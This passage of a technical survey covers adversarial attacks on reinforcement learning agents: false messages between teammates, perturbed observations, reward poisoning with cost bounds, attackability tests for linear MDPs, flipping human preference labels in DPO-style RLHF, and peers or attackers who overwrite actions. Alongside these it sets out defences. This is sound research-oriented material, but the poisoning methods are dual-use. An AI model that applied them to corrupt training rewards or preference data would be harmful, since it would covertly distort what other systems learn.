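A mixture of filters helps because the attacker can't prepare for a particular one. Suppose there are two filters and two attacks. Each filter keeps the return at 40 against one attack but lets it fall to 28 against the other, and each is weak against a different attack. An attacker who knew which filter was in use could always hold the team to 28. If the defender picks either filter with equal probability, the team averages 34 against both attacks.

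In the two predator tasks and two StarCraft battles, the mixture's expected return was only 2% to 11% higher than that of a single filter. The guarantee that no attacker can push the expected return below a known level holds only at a true equilibrium. Training only approximates the best attacker at each round, so a better one may exist.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, doubt that reconstruction is practical. A message is useful because it contains information the receiver lacks, so if an attacker replaces "the gate is closed" with something unrelated, the filter may have nothing from which to recover the original. Their method, ADMAC, instead reduces the influence of doubtful messages. Each message adds to the agent's preference for each action, and a second network multiplies that contribution by a weight between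 0 and 1, based on the agent's own observations. Suppose the agent's own preferences are 1 for right and 0 for left, and a false message adds 3 for left. The agent goes left 88% of the time if the message has full weight, but only 33% if the weight is 0.1.

ADMAC's weighting network learns to recognise messages that favour the action the agent would have chosen without interference. In three tasks with five agents each, ADMAC had the best overall performance of four methods as the chance of an attack on each message rose from 0 to 30%. The network was least accurate in Treasure Hunt, where each agent knows only the position of its own treasure and needs others to collect it. It recognised 79% of the messages that favoured the agent's original choice, compared with 90% in its best task. An agent can hardly check a message against its own experience when that message is its only source of the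 information. The attackers in these tests altered messages one at a time by noise, random search or gradients. None trained over whole episodes against the defence, unlike the attacker that defeated Xue and colleagues' filter.

With voting, an agent doesn't have to judge individual messages. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning* describes the ablated message ensemble (AME), in which the agent chooses an action from each of many small subsets of its messages and then follows the consensus. Suppose an agent receives four messages, one of them false, and chooses an action from each separately. The false message controls one vote, so any action with two or more votes has the support of at least one honest message. If the agent uses pairs instead, the false message is in three of the six, so an action needs four votes for the same guarantee. An action that meets the threshold has honest support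 but may not be the best action.

The drawback of voting is that it treats a single honest warning the same as a single lie. If only one teammate has seen that the gate is closed, its message counts as just one vote in four. Yu and colleagues found that AME gave some protection under attack but performed poorly without one, which they attribute to the loss of information that only one agent has. Their strongest setting was also partly outside AME's guarantee. When each of four messages has a 30% chance of being false, two or more are false about 35% of the time, and honest messages are then no longer the majority.

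### Making the policy itself more robust

Voting needs several sources, so an agent with a single camera has to rely on a policy that copes with false observations. There are three main ways to train such a policy.

Smoothness regularisation adds a penalty during training whenever a permitted change to the observation would alter the agent's action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues (2020) justify it with a bound. Let D be the greatest total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions) between what the policy does in a state and what it does in a state the attacker could show instead. The most the agent can lose in any state is then

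2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward) × D

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor multiplying D is about 19,800. The agent's return can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if no false observation shifts the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. The bound explains why smoothness should help, but few useful policies will be smooth enough for it to guarantee much.

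For some networks, a program can give a stronger guarantee for individual actions by proving that no change within the budget would alter the agent's choice in a given frame. In the Atari game Pong, an attacker who could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21, the maximum, to −21. An agent with the smoothness penalty kept its 21 points, and the guarantee covered every action it took. In RoadRunner, a more complicated game, the guarantee covered only 47.5% of actions. Guaranteeing total reward is infeasible in most tasks, because once a single action might change, the agent may reach states that the proof doesn't cover.

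Smoothness also lowers reward where neighbouring states require different actions. At the two junctions, a perfectly smooth policy has p = q, so its average reward is 0.5 if the junctions are equally common, even without an attack.

Another approach is to train the agent against an attacker. Early versions used weak attackers and often did more harm than good. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, an agent attacked this way on half its training steps scored 174 even when nobody attacked it afterwards, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent. Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead alternate between training the best attacker they can against the current agent and training the agent against that attacker. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will withstand attackers it didn't face in training.

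The third option is to give the agent memory. If the attacker follows a fixed rule, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which past observations and actions help reveal the true state. An agent that left the junction and has moved right twice must be at C2, whatever its sensor reports. In the grid with traps, a controller with eight internal memory states almost eliminated the attacker's effect. Exact methods like this don't scale to large tasks, so the researchers used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

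They compared the three approaches on four simulated robots. Each cell in the table gives the average reward without an attack, followed by the lowest average across six kinds of attack. For each approach, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
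| Memory only | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Smoothness only | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Learned attacker only | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Learned attacker and memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| All three | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

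Memory alone helped little, presumably because an agent trained without attacks has no reason to learn to discount false observations. Smoothness alone helped most in Ant and HalfCheetah, but it halved the unattacked reward in HalfCheetah. The combination was the most robust on all four robots and reduced the unattacked reward by at most 14%. The attacks still reduced these agents' reward by 16% to 46% from its unattacked level.

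Results from recent attacks on teams are less encouraging. Many of the agents that Andam and colleagues attacked had recurrent networks, which carry information between steps as an LSTM does. The Align attack still worked on them, which agrees with the "memory only" row. Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM against teams trained with ROMANCE, a method that exposes a team to a varied population of attackers. In the six StarCraft and football environments, ROMANCE lowered the unattacked win rate by 2 to 10 percentage points. Under AdapAM, it raised the win rate by at most 2 points, and in four of the six environments the ROMANCE-trained team still never won. Neither paper tested smoothness regularisation, nor did Standen and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the best results on single robots would hold for teams.

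## Altered rewards and false preference judgements

A false reward arrives after the agent has acted, so unlike a false observation, it can only change what the agent learns. In reward poisoning, an attacker edits the reward after the environment has produced it and before the learner receives it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that recommendation systems often take their rewards from clicks and purchases, and conversational systems from how pleased the user sounds. An ordinary user can fake any of these signals, so an attacker may not need to break into the system.

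The cost of the attack is the sum of |r − r̂| over all steps, where r is the true reward and r̂ is the reward the learner receives.

### Lowering the alternatives

Suppose an attacker wants the agent at the junction to go left, which is worth 1, although going right is worth 1.458. Adding 0.5 to the reward for going left would work, but the agent would then go left on nearly every run, and the attacker would have to add 0.5 each time. The attacker can change the rewards much less overall by subtracting 0.5 from the first reward on the route to the right instead. Going right then appears to be worth 0.958, so the agent prefers left, and the attacker has to alter a reward only when the agent goes right.

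How often that happens depends on the learner. Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always following the best policy. A no-regret learner's average regret per run shrinks towards zero, so once left appears best, it has to go right less and less often. The table shows the attacker's cost if the agent goes right about √T times in T runs.

| Runs | Raising the reward for left | Lowering the reward for right |
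|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,950 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 499,500 | 500 |

The attacker can subtract less in total by subtracting more each time the agent goes right. Subtracting 0.5 makes right look only 0.042 worse than left, so the agent may need many trips to tell them apart. Subtracting 1 makes it look 0.542 worse. If the learner's regret under the false rewards is at most R, it goes right at most R/0.042 times when the attacker subtracts 0.5 and R/0.542 times when the attacker subtracts 1. The total subtracted is then at most 11.9R and 1.8R, respectively.

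The attacker can't always lower the rewards of the alternatives far enough. Suppose going left gave no reward, and the system rejected any reward below zero. The attacker could cut the reward at the end of the corridor from 2 to 0, but the two routes would then tie, and breaking the tie would mean adding a reward to every left turn. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that, when rewards are unbounded, an attacker can impose any target policy on any learner with near-optimal regret, and the total manipulation required grows no faster than √T. When rewards are bounded, their attack achieves the same rate but must also change the agent's actions.

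### A limit on each change

Zhang and colleagues cap each reward change at Δ but do not cap the total. They study a tabular Q-learning agent and an attacker who can see its Q-values. Let g be the largest gap, across all states, between the true Q-values of the best action and the target action.

If an attacker changes the reward by at most Δ at every step, the discounted changes add up to at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, or Δ/(1 − γ), so the attacker can't permanently move any Q-value further than that. It can raise the target action's Q-value and lower the best action's, but if Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2, where g is the original gap between the two values, it can't close the gap and the attack must fail.

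The attack is certain to be possible if Δ is above a second threshold:

Δ₃ = (1 + γ)g/2

To prove this, Zhang and colleagues start from the Q-values the attacker would like the agent to learn. They raise the target action's true value by Δ/(1 + γ), lower the others by the same amount, and work out which rewards would produce these values. No reward has to change by more than Δ. The target action then wins by a margin of

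ε = 2Δ/(1 + γ) − g = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ)

At the junction, g is 0.458 and γ is 0.9, so the attack is impossible if Δ is below 0.023 and possible if it is above 0.435. The attacker can raise the single reward on the left and lower all four on the right by Δ each, which changes the comparison by Δ(1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or 4.439Δ. This exceeds g once Δ is above about 0.103, so neither threshold is close to the true boundary.

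Zhang and colleagues also found that the thresholds were loose. In a corridor of five squares, Δ₃ was 0.132, yet every attack they tried worked with changes of at most 0.1. In the same corridor, an attacker could do much better by watching the agent learn. An attack with fixed false rewards and a limit of 0.2 left the agent's Q-values at odds with the target policy for about 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack with a limit of 1 needed only about 30 steps. It lured the agent to the most distant state where the attacker wanted to change the agent's behaviour, fixed the action there, and then worked through the nearer states. The larger limit explains only part of the improvement, because raising it helped the fixed attacks much less. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks had no advantage.

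As a defence, Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is better than the others by a wide margin. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the margins, but would help only if the attacker's limit stayed the same.

### When actions share features

Storing action values in a table protects an agent from fixed cheap talk messages during training, but it makes reward poisoning easier because the attacker can lower the value of one action without affecting the rest. With function approximation, an altered reward for one action also changes the estimates for others, which can make the attack fail.

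An example task lasts one step and has three actions, each described by two numbers called features. Action A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (½, ½). The reward is the first feature times a weight θ₁ plus the second times a weight θ₂, so it is θ₁ for A, θ₂ for B and their average for C. If the true weights are θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₂ = 0.4, the reward for C is 0.6.

An attacker who wants the agent to choose C can't make it strictly the best, because C's estimated reward is the average of those for A and B, and an average never exceeds both. At most, the attacker can create a three-way tie. Inflating the reward for C doesn't help against a learner that fits this model, since the learner will raise its estimates for A and B too. If each action had its own feature, the attacker could report 0 for A and B, leave C at 0.6, and make C the best by 0.6.

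This protection depends on which action the attacker targets. An attacker who preferred B could report weights of 0 and 0.4, which would make B best by 0.2. The protection would also prevent the agent from learning that C was the best action if it really were.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turn this idea into an exact test for linear MDPs. In these MDPs, a function φ maps each state-action pair to a d-dimensional feature vector of length at most 1. The reward at step h of an episode is φ(s, a) · θₕ, where θₕ is a vector of weights, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. A tabular MDP is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature.

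They call a linear MDP attackable with respect to a target policy π† if, for every no-regret learner, some attack meets two conditions with high probability once the number of episodes T is large enough:

- the learner follows π† in all but o(T) episodes, at every step and state that π† itself reaches;
- the total cost of the attack is o(T).

The notation o(T) means an amount that becomes negligible relative to T, as √T does.

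To find out whether an MDP is attackable, the analyst looks for false reward weights θ†ₕ, one vector for each step, that make the margin ε as large as possible under three constraints:

- **Margin:** Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ ε + Q†(s, a) for every other action a. Q† is the Q-value under the false rewards, so the target action must beat every alternative by at least ε.
- **No charge for obedience:** φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ. The false weights must give the true reward for the target action, so the attacker pays nothing while the learner follows the target policy.
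- **Size:** ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d. The false weights must stay within the limit that the model sets for true ones, which also limits each change to a reward.

The margin and obedience constraints apply only at states that π† reaches. The optimization problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. The MDP is attackable if and only if the largest possible margin, ε*, is above zero. In the example with target C, the obedience constraint requires the two false weights to add up to 1.2. The best choice is 0.6 for each, which gives ε* = 0, so the task is not attackable.

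### Why the test is exact

If ε* is positive, the solution provides the attack. The attacker replaces the reward with the one that the false weights imply whenever the learner departs from the target policy π†, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary MDP in which π† is the best policy. Every episode with a departure adds at least ε* to the learner's regret, so the number of such episodes is at most that regret divided by ε*. For a no-regret learner, this number is o(T). Each change is bounded in size, so the total change to the rewards is also o(T).

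For the other direction, it is enough to find one no-regret learner that no attack can control with only small total changes to the rewards. The argument is easiest to see in the one-step case, which Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) solved first in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* In their example, the target's features are (0, 1) and its two rivals' features are (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are both 1, so the target's reward is 1 and the rivals' rewards are 3 and 1.

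Suppose an attack with only o(T) corruption made the learner choose the target almost every time. The learner would then receive about T genuine rewards for the target, so it would correctly estimate the second weight as 1. The attacker could influence only the estimate of the first weight, α. The rivals' rewards would appear to be 2 + α and 2 − α, and at least one of these is 2 or more, so the learner would not keep choosing the target. Adding the mediocre rival at (−1, 2) makes the task robust, because without it the attacker could set α to −2 and the remaining rival's reward would appear to be 0.

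Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend this argument to many steps with LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values by linear regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. They use stronger regularisation than usual and prove that the algorithm still has the no-regret property. Suppose an attack succeeded with total reward changes that grew more slowly than T. The learner would visit every part of the target path a number of times proportional to T, so the attacker's effect on the average reward there would vanish. The proof works backwards from the last step to show that the learner's estimates along the path would approach the true values. The attacker could still distort the estimates only in directions that the path's features do not cover. But the learner would keep choosing the target actions, so its estimates must rate those actions at least as highly as the alternatives. The true weights along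 the path, combined with the false ones elsewhere, would then satisfy all the constraints with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible if ε* is negative. For ε* = 0 the paper gives a shorter argument, which covers only attacks of the form that the program describes.

An environment that fails the test may still be vulnerable to an attack that makes large changes to the rewards. In Wang and colleagues' example, an attacker could report a reward of −0.5 every time the learner chose the target. With α at 0, the rivals would then appear to give −1 each, making the target the least bad option. The attacker would have to change the reward by 1.5 in nearly every round.

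The result also guarantees only that some learner is safe. An agent that ignored the features and estimated each action's reward separately would be easy to fool in the same environment. In an attackable environment, even a robust algorithm may not help. Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker can control Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to withstand corrupted rewards, by altering rewards by a total of only o(T) over T rounds.

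Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues connect their test to the tabular threshold. They state that ε* = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ) when every pair has its own feature and the limit Δ replaces the size constraint. This is the margin of Zhang and colleagues' construction, but that construction also raises the target action's reward, which the obedience constraint forbids. At the junction with Δ = 0.5, it would raise the reported reward for every left turn to 1.26, a change of 0.26 on almost every run. The formula correctly describes how far one particular attack can shift the agent's preferences, but it doesn't show that the attack changes rewards only slightly overall or that no other attack achieves a larger margin.

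The attacker doesn't have to know the rewards and transitions in advance. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker steers the learner for about √T episodes while estimating the information it needs, then switches to penalising departures from the target. The total amount of manipulation grows roughly as T^(3/4). The proof relies on further assumptions, including one about how well the learner copes with the switch.

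### Tests on simulated robots

Few realistic tasks are linear in any obvious set of features, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their theory on such tasks using CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features in which a task looks approximately linear. They applied it to three control tasks and to FrozenLake, a small grid world. CTRL finds different features each time it runs, and the program's result varied with them, so the researchers could collect 100 versions with each result. They then attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

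The attacker wanted the robot in Half-Cheetah to run backwards, the car in MountainCar to climb the wrong hill, the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright, and the agent in FrozenLake to miss its goal. The researchers checked whether the victim learned this behaviour and whether the attacker's interference slowed down compared with a straight line fitted to the first 500 episodes. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction.

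| Task | Predicted attackable: spending slowed | Predicted attackable: target learned | Predicted robust: spending did not slow | Predicted robust: target not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were good, but they apply to the learned features, not the task itself. Some versions of Half-Cheetah were labelled robust and others vulnerable, so it makes no sense to call the task itself robust. The researchers say there may be no guarantee for the original environment, and they acknowledge that their two measures of success are imperfect. They also stopped CTRL early and tuned it by hand to obtain enough versions of each kind. A failed attack on a version labelled robust is weaker evidence than a successful attack on one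 labelled vulnerable, because a different attack might have worked.

The judgement can also be sensitive to noise. The researchers added noise to artificial linear MDPs and checked whether the sign of ε* changed. With the most noise in the reward weights, the sign stayed the same in at least 98% of clear cases but in only 60% of those where ε* was within 0.1 of zero. Even low levels of noise in the features often reversed it. This is a serious limitation for deep reinforcement learning, where the analyst has to estimate the features.

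### Flipping preference judgements

When an agent learns from human comparisons, an attacker can change its goal by reversing some of the recorded answers. Suppose ten people compare the two routes from the junction, and eight prefer the right-hand one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on such answers without first fitting a reward function. In its simplest form, with a starting policy that chooses each route equally often and a strength parameter β of 1, DPO produces a policy that goes right 80% of the time. Each answer flipped from right to left lowers this by ten percentage points, so after four flips the agent goes left 60% of the time.

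*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* works out which answers to flip in a larger dataset. It studies log-linear policies, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. For these policies, flipping an answer has the same effect on the training gradient whatever the current weights are. If the weights imply a probability p for the recorded answer, that answer pulls them in its own direction with strength 1 − p, and the flipped answer pulls them in the opposite direction with strength p. The total change is therefore (1 − p) + p = 1, multiplied by β and by the difference between the two actions' features.

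Every possible flip therefore adds a known, fixed vector to the gradient. Training ends where the gradient is zero, so to make it end at the weights the attacker wants, the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to −g†, where g† is the gradient of the unpoisoned loss at those weights. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, so the paper proposes two approximate methods. The greedy method repeatedly flips the answer whose vector is most closely aligned with the remaining difference between −g† and the sum so far. The other method uses lattice reduction, a technique for searching whole-number combinations, and is practical only for small datasets.

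The same geometry limits what the attacker can do. The features have length at most 1, so one flip moves the gradient by at most 2β, and an exact attack needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. A more detailed bound rules out any exact attack with K flips if

‖g†‖² > B² [K + μK(K − 1)]

Here B is the length of the longest flip vector, and μ measures how closely any two of the vectors align, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. With B = 1, this bound allows seven flips to cover a distance of 7 if some of the vectors are parallel, but only 2.65 if they are all perpendicular. Varied comparisons are therefore harder to exploit than near-copies of one comparison.

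The researchers tested both methods on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They chose seven answers to flip, calculated the target that those flips would produce, and gave the methods only that target. Both methods identified exactly those seven answers. The greedy method took about 0.00014 seconds and the lattice method took 0.69 seconds. On the paper's measure of distance between policies, the poisoned policy was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean data.

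Because the researchers built the target from seven flips, they knew that a solution existed. An attacker who started from a desired behaviour might find that no set of flips produced it. Seven answers out of 50 is also a large share to control. The effect of a flip is fixed only for log-linear policies. When a neural network changes its internal features during training, the effect depends on its current parameters, so an attacker can't add up the vectors in advance. Attackers can also insert new comparisons, but the paper cites earlier theoretical work in which the number they need grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

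### One poisoned agent among many

In federated reinforcement learning, several agents train separately on the same task and send their updated policies to a server, which combines them and sends the result back. Their experience stays private, so the server can't inspect the rewards. In *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Etesami and Rathi study an attacker who alters one agent's rewards while keeping them within a fixed distance of the true ones.

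The attacker doesn't know the MDP but has to work out which false rewards will do the most harm. Many of these agents train a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and share it with the server along with the policy. Each new round overwrites the critic and erases anything the attacker has learned. Ma and colleagues therefore give the attacker a public critic, which it exchanges with the server, and a private critic, which it keeps from round to round and uses to calculate the false rewards.

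They prove that the damage to the group grows with the square of the permitted distance, so doubling that distance quadruples the damage. The damage also increases with the learning rate and decreases with the size of the group. In experiments ranging from pole balancing to simulated running, their attack consistently lowered performance and did more harm than the attacks they compared it with.

A larger group offers no such protection when all its members receive the same reward. Choi, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, place a cube in an arena where up to ten simulated robots are learning to walk. When one robot touches the cube, every robot receives a reward of 100, as much as each could earn from 100 steps of perfect walking. The others receive it for whatever they were doing at the time. The researchers have not yet published measurements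 of the effect.

### Limiting and checking the damage

A range check would stop the cube, because no legitimate reward in that task comes near 100, but it would miss an attacker who subtracts 0.5 from a reward and stays within the normal range. Stronger defences are designed on the assumption that some false rewards will get through. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is part of the research on training agents under that assumption.

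One way to do this is to assume that total corruption will not exceed some amount C, and to reject an action only when the evidence against it is too strong for that much corruption to explain. The attack in the table near the start of this section needed a total corruption of 50 over 10,000 runs because the agent went right only about 100 times. Suppose the agent had assumed C = 50 and insisted on trying each route 110 times. The same amount of corruption could have lowered the average reward for going right by at most 50/110, to just over 1, and the agent would still have found the better route. But the agent would lose about 50 in reward on its 110 trips to the left, even if nobody attacked. In this example, guarding against a given amount of corruption means losing about the same amount of reward. The protection also ends if total corruption exceeds C.

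A designer who can verify some rewards against a trusted source should concentrate on the actions that the agent has learned to avoid. The attack that needs few changes leaves the reward for going left unchanged, so 9,900 of the 10,000 runs contain no altered rewards. A random check of 100 runs would miss every altered reward more than a third of the time, whereas checking a single trip to the right would reveal the attack.

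For preference data, the equivalent check is to ask other people to repeat some of the comparisons. If seven of 50 answers were flipped, repeating ten comparisons at random would include at least one flipped answer about 81% of the time. But people often honestly disagree about which answer is better, so one reversed judgement is weak evidence of tampering. Estimating how reliable each rater is helps if the false answers come from a few people, but an attacker who can edit the stored dataset can spread the flips across many raters.

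## Peers who change what an agent's actions lead to

When several agents share an environment, the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do at the same time. A hostile agent can therefore mislead a learner just by changing its own behavior, even when every observation and reward the learner receives is genuine.

Call the other agent the peer, and let π₁(b | s) be the probability that it takes action b in state s. As long as the peer's policy stays fixed, the learner faces an ordinary MDP whose transitions and rewards are averages over the peer's actions:

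P₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ π₁(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

R₁(s, a) = Σ π₁(b | s) R(s, a, b)

Both sums run over the peer's possible actions b. P₁ is the effective transition function and R₁ the effective reward.

### A gate in the corridor

Suppose the peer can open or shut a gate at the entrance to the corridor. If the agent turns right and the gate is open, it reaches C1 as before. If the gate is shut, the episode ends with no reward. When the peer opens the gate with probability p, going right leads to C1 with probability p and is worth 1.458p. At p = 0.9, going right is worth 1.31, which is more than the 1 for going left. If the peer lowers p below 0.686, left becomes better and the agent learns to go left.

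The agent has correctly learned that left is the better choice alongside that peer. But if the peer goes back to opening the gate 90% of the time once the agent's policy is fixed, the agent loses 0.31 on every run.

A peer can also change the effective reward. Suppose the gate is always open, but with probability q the peer reaches the end of the corridor first and takes half the reward of 2. The effective reward there is 2 − q, and going right is worth 0.729(2 − q), which is less than 1 when q is above 0.63.

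A peer can only choose among outcomes its own actions can produce. If a shut gate merely delayed the agent by one step, going right would always be worth at least 0.9 × 1.458, or 1.31, and nothing the peer did would make left the better choice.

### When a peer can force a policy

Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) study this kind of attack in general in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker replaces the peer's default policy before the victim starts to train. The victim then learns a policy that is optimal, or within ε of optimal, for the effective MDP. The attack succeeds if every such policy follows the target policy in the states that the target policy visits. The attacker also wants to keep the peer's new policy as close as possible to the default, so the change is hard to notice.

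As the previous section noted, an attacker who can set rewards without limit can always force a target policy. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that for a peer, even deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method can decide every case unless P = NP. The problem is hard because the peer's policy affects both which states the victim reaches and what rewards it receives there.

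The proof in the full version of *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a game between the two agents. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and solving it means assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause is true. The game starts at a random clause, and the peer sends the victim to one of its three terms. At "x", the target action leads to a reward that the peer controls, while the alternative gives a fixed reward, so the target action is best only if the peer's reward is high. At "not x", the target action gives no reward and the alternative leads to that same peer-controlled reward, so the target action is best only if the peer's reward is negative. The peer has a single policy for the reward on x, so it can't rely on "x" in one clause and "not x" in another. It can therefore force the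 target policy exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This result gives a defender little protection, because it concerns the hardest cases and an attacker only has to solve one particular environment. If the peer can affect rewards but not transitions, and the victim visits every state whatever the peer does, standard software can find the best attack efficiently.

Mohammadi and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how far the peer must depart from its default. For a single state, the cost is the sum of the absolute changes in the peer's action probabilities. The limit is:

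cost ≥ ½ (1 − γ) χ / (largest reward + γ × largest value)

Here χ is the greatest advantage that any action has over the target action while the peer follows its default. The largest value is the highest expected return from any state under the default and target policies. At the gate, with a default of p = 0.9 and a target of "go left", χ is 0.312 and the largest reward and value are both 2, so the limit is 0.004. The attacker has to move 0.214 of probability from "open" to "shut", at a cost of 0.428. The limit is about a hundred times too low here, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a real attack.

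The experiments show that practical search methods can find attacks. In one task, the victim chooses left or right in each of nine states, gaining 5 if its choice matches the peer's and losing 5 if it doesn't. The peer normally goes left, and the attacker wants the victim always to go right. The researchers' search found attacks that changed the peer's behavior less than the obvious approach of having it always go right. The attack became harder when the victim was further from optimal or when the peer followed the attacker's policy only part of the time.

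In another task, neural networks controlled two agents moving on a plane. The victim's reward rose as it got closer to a goal and fell when it was near the peer. The attacker wanted the victim to stay about three units from the goal. When the attacker put enough weight on success, newly trained victims kept almost exactly that distance on average. Each victim trained against a peer whose policy no longer changed, so these results don't show how well the attack works in a group where all the agents are still learning.

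### Overwriting actions and rewards

A peer controls only its own actions. In action poisoning, an attacker has more power over what the learner's actions lead to, because it can overwrite them before they reach the environment. For example, the learner chooses "right", the environment carries out "left", and the learner records the result under "right".

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) compares action poisoning with reward poisoning against a group of learners. As in the test for linear MDPs, an attack is efficient and successful only if the total amount of manipulation and the number of departures from the target policy both grow more slowly than the number of time steps, so the attacker must not interfere when the agents follow that policy.

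They prove that changing only actions can fail, and so can changing only rewards if the false rewards must stay within the normal range. One of their games shows why. Two agents play two rounds, each choosing to cooperate or defect. If both defect in the first round, each gets 0.2, and they are likely to move to a poor state where defecting again pays 0.1. If only one defects, each gets 0.5, and they are likely to move to a rich state where joint defection pays 0.9. The attacker wants both agents to defect in every round. The table gives an agent's expected total reward for defecting and for cooperating in the first round, if both agents defect in the second.

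| Attack on an agent that cooperates | Obey | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| Cut its reward to 0 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Change its action to "defect" | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Do both | 0.38 | 0.18 |

If the attacker only cuts the reward, the agent still gets the better future that cooperation brings. If the attacker only changes the action, the agent loses that future, but no available action is worse than the one the attacker wants, so the attacker can at best make obeying and disobeying equally good for the agent. Doing both makes obeying strictly better than disobeying.

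The combined attack works against any group of no-regret learners, provided the target policy always earns some reward. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment or the learning algorithms. If it doesn't know which policy would serve it best, it can explore first, and against one standard algorithm the total attack cost over K episodes still grows only as K^(2/3). In simulations of this game, the combined attack's cost grew more slowly than time, while the two simpler attacks' costs grew in proportion to it. All three attacks were efficient when the target was to defect only in the rich state. These results agree with the theory. However, the attacker must control every agent's actions and rewards, which is far more access than a hostile peer has.

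### One false payoff in a group

An attacker may be able to move a whole group of agents by deceiving one of them. An earlier section described how an agent that never updates can move the others when they average their estimates with its own. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, show that deceiving one agent can also move the group when the agents share nothing and each sees only its own payoff. They study strongly monotone games, which have a single Nash equilibrium that suitable learning algorithms are known to reach.

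Suppose two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 10 minus 0.05 times their combined output, and each unit costs 1 to make. At equilibrium each firm makes 60 units and earns 180. An attacker falsifies the profits that firm A sees, so that its most profitable output always appears 10 units lower than it is. Firm A cuts production, firm B responds by expanding, and they settle at 46.7 and 66.7 units. Firm A's profit falls to 156 and firm B's rises to 222, although nobody has interfered with firm B.

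The attacker has to lie less as the firms settle, because it chooses a false profit curve that peaks where it meets the true one. At that peak, 46.7 units, firm A sees its true profit of 155.6, so the attacker has to lie only when firm A experiments. If firm A tried 56.7 units, for example, it would really earn 160.6, but the attacker would report 150.6.

Yao and colleagues prove that the total change to the payoffs grows more slowly than the number of rounds against any algorithm that converges at a polynomial rate. Against the fastest possible algorithm, their limit on this total grows as T^(5/6) over T rounds. The average change per round then falls only tenfold over a million rounds, so the attack still requires substantial changes to the payoffs. The attacker must also know the victim's payoff function.

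Misleading faster learners takes less corruption because they stop experimenting sooner. A designer can make agents harder to attack by slowing their learning, but this greatly delays convergence. With the best setting that Yao and colleagues derive for one leading algorithm, agents still reach the true equilibrium even if total corruption grows as fast as T^0.9, where T is the number of rounds. However, their squared error shrinks in proportion to T^(−0.067), compared with T^(−0.5) for the fastest setting with no attack. Over a million rounds, these factors are about 0.4 and 0.001.

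Deceiving one firm moved the group to a different outcome in simulated markets of 10, 50 and 100 firms. The shift was smaller in larger markets, at least partly because the victim had less output to give up. The equilibrium output is 16.4 units per firm with ten firms and 1.8 with a hundred.

### Copying a rival's experiments

Firm B may be able to achieve much the same result without falsifying anything. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies learners that decide which way to move by making small random changes to their actions and observing how their payoffs respond. This method works only if the other agents' changes are unrelated to the learner's own.

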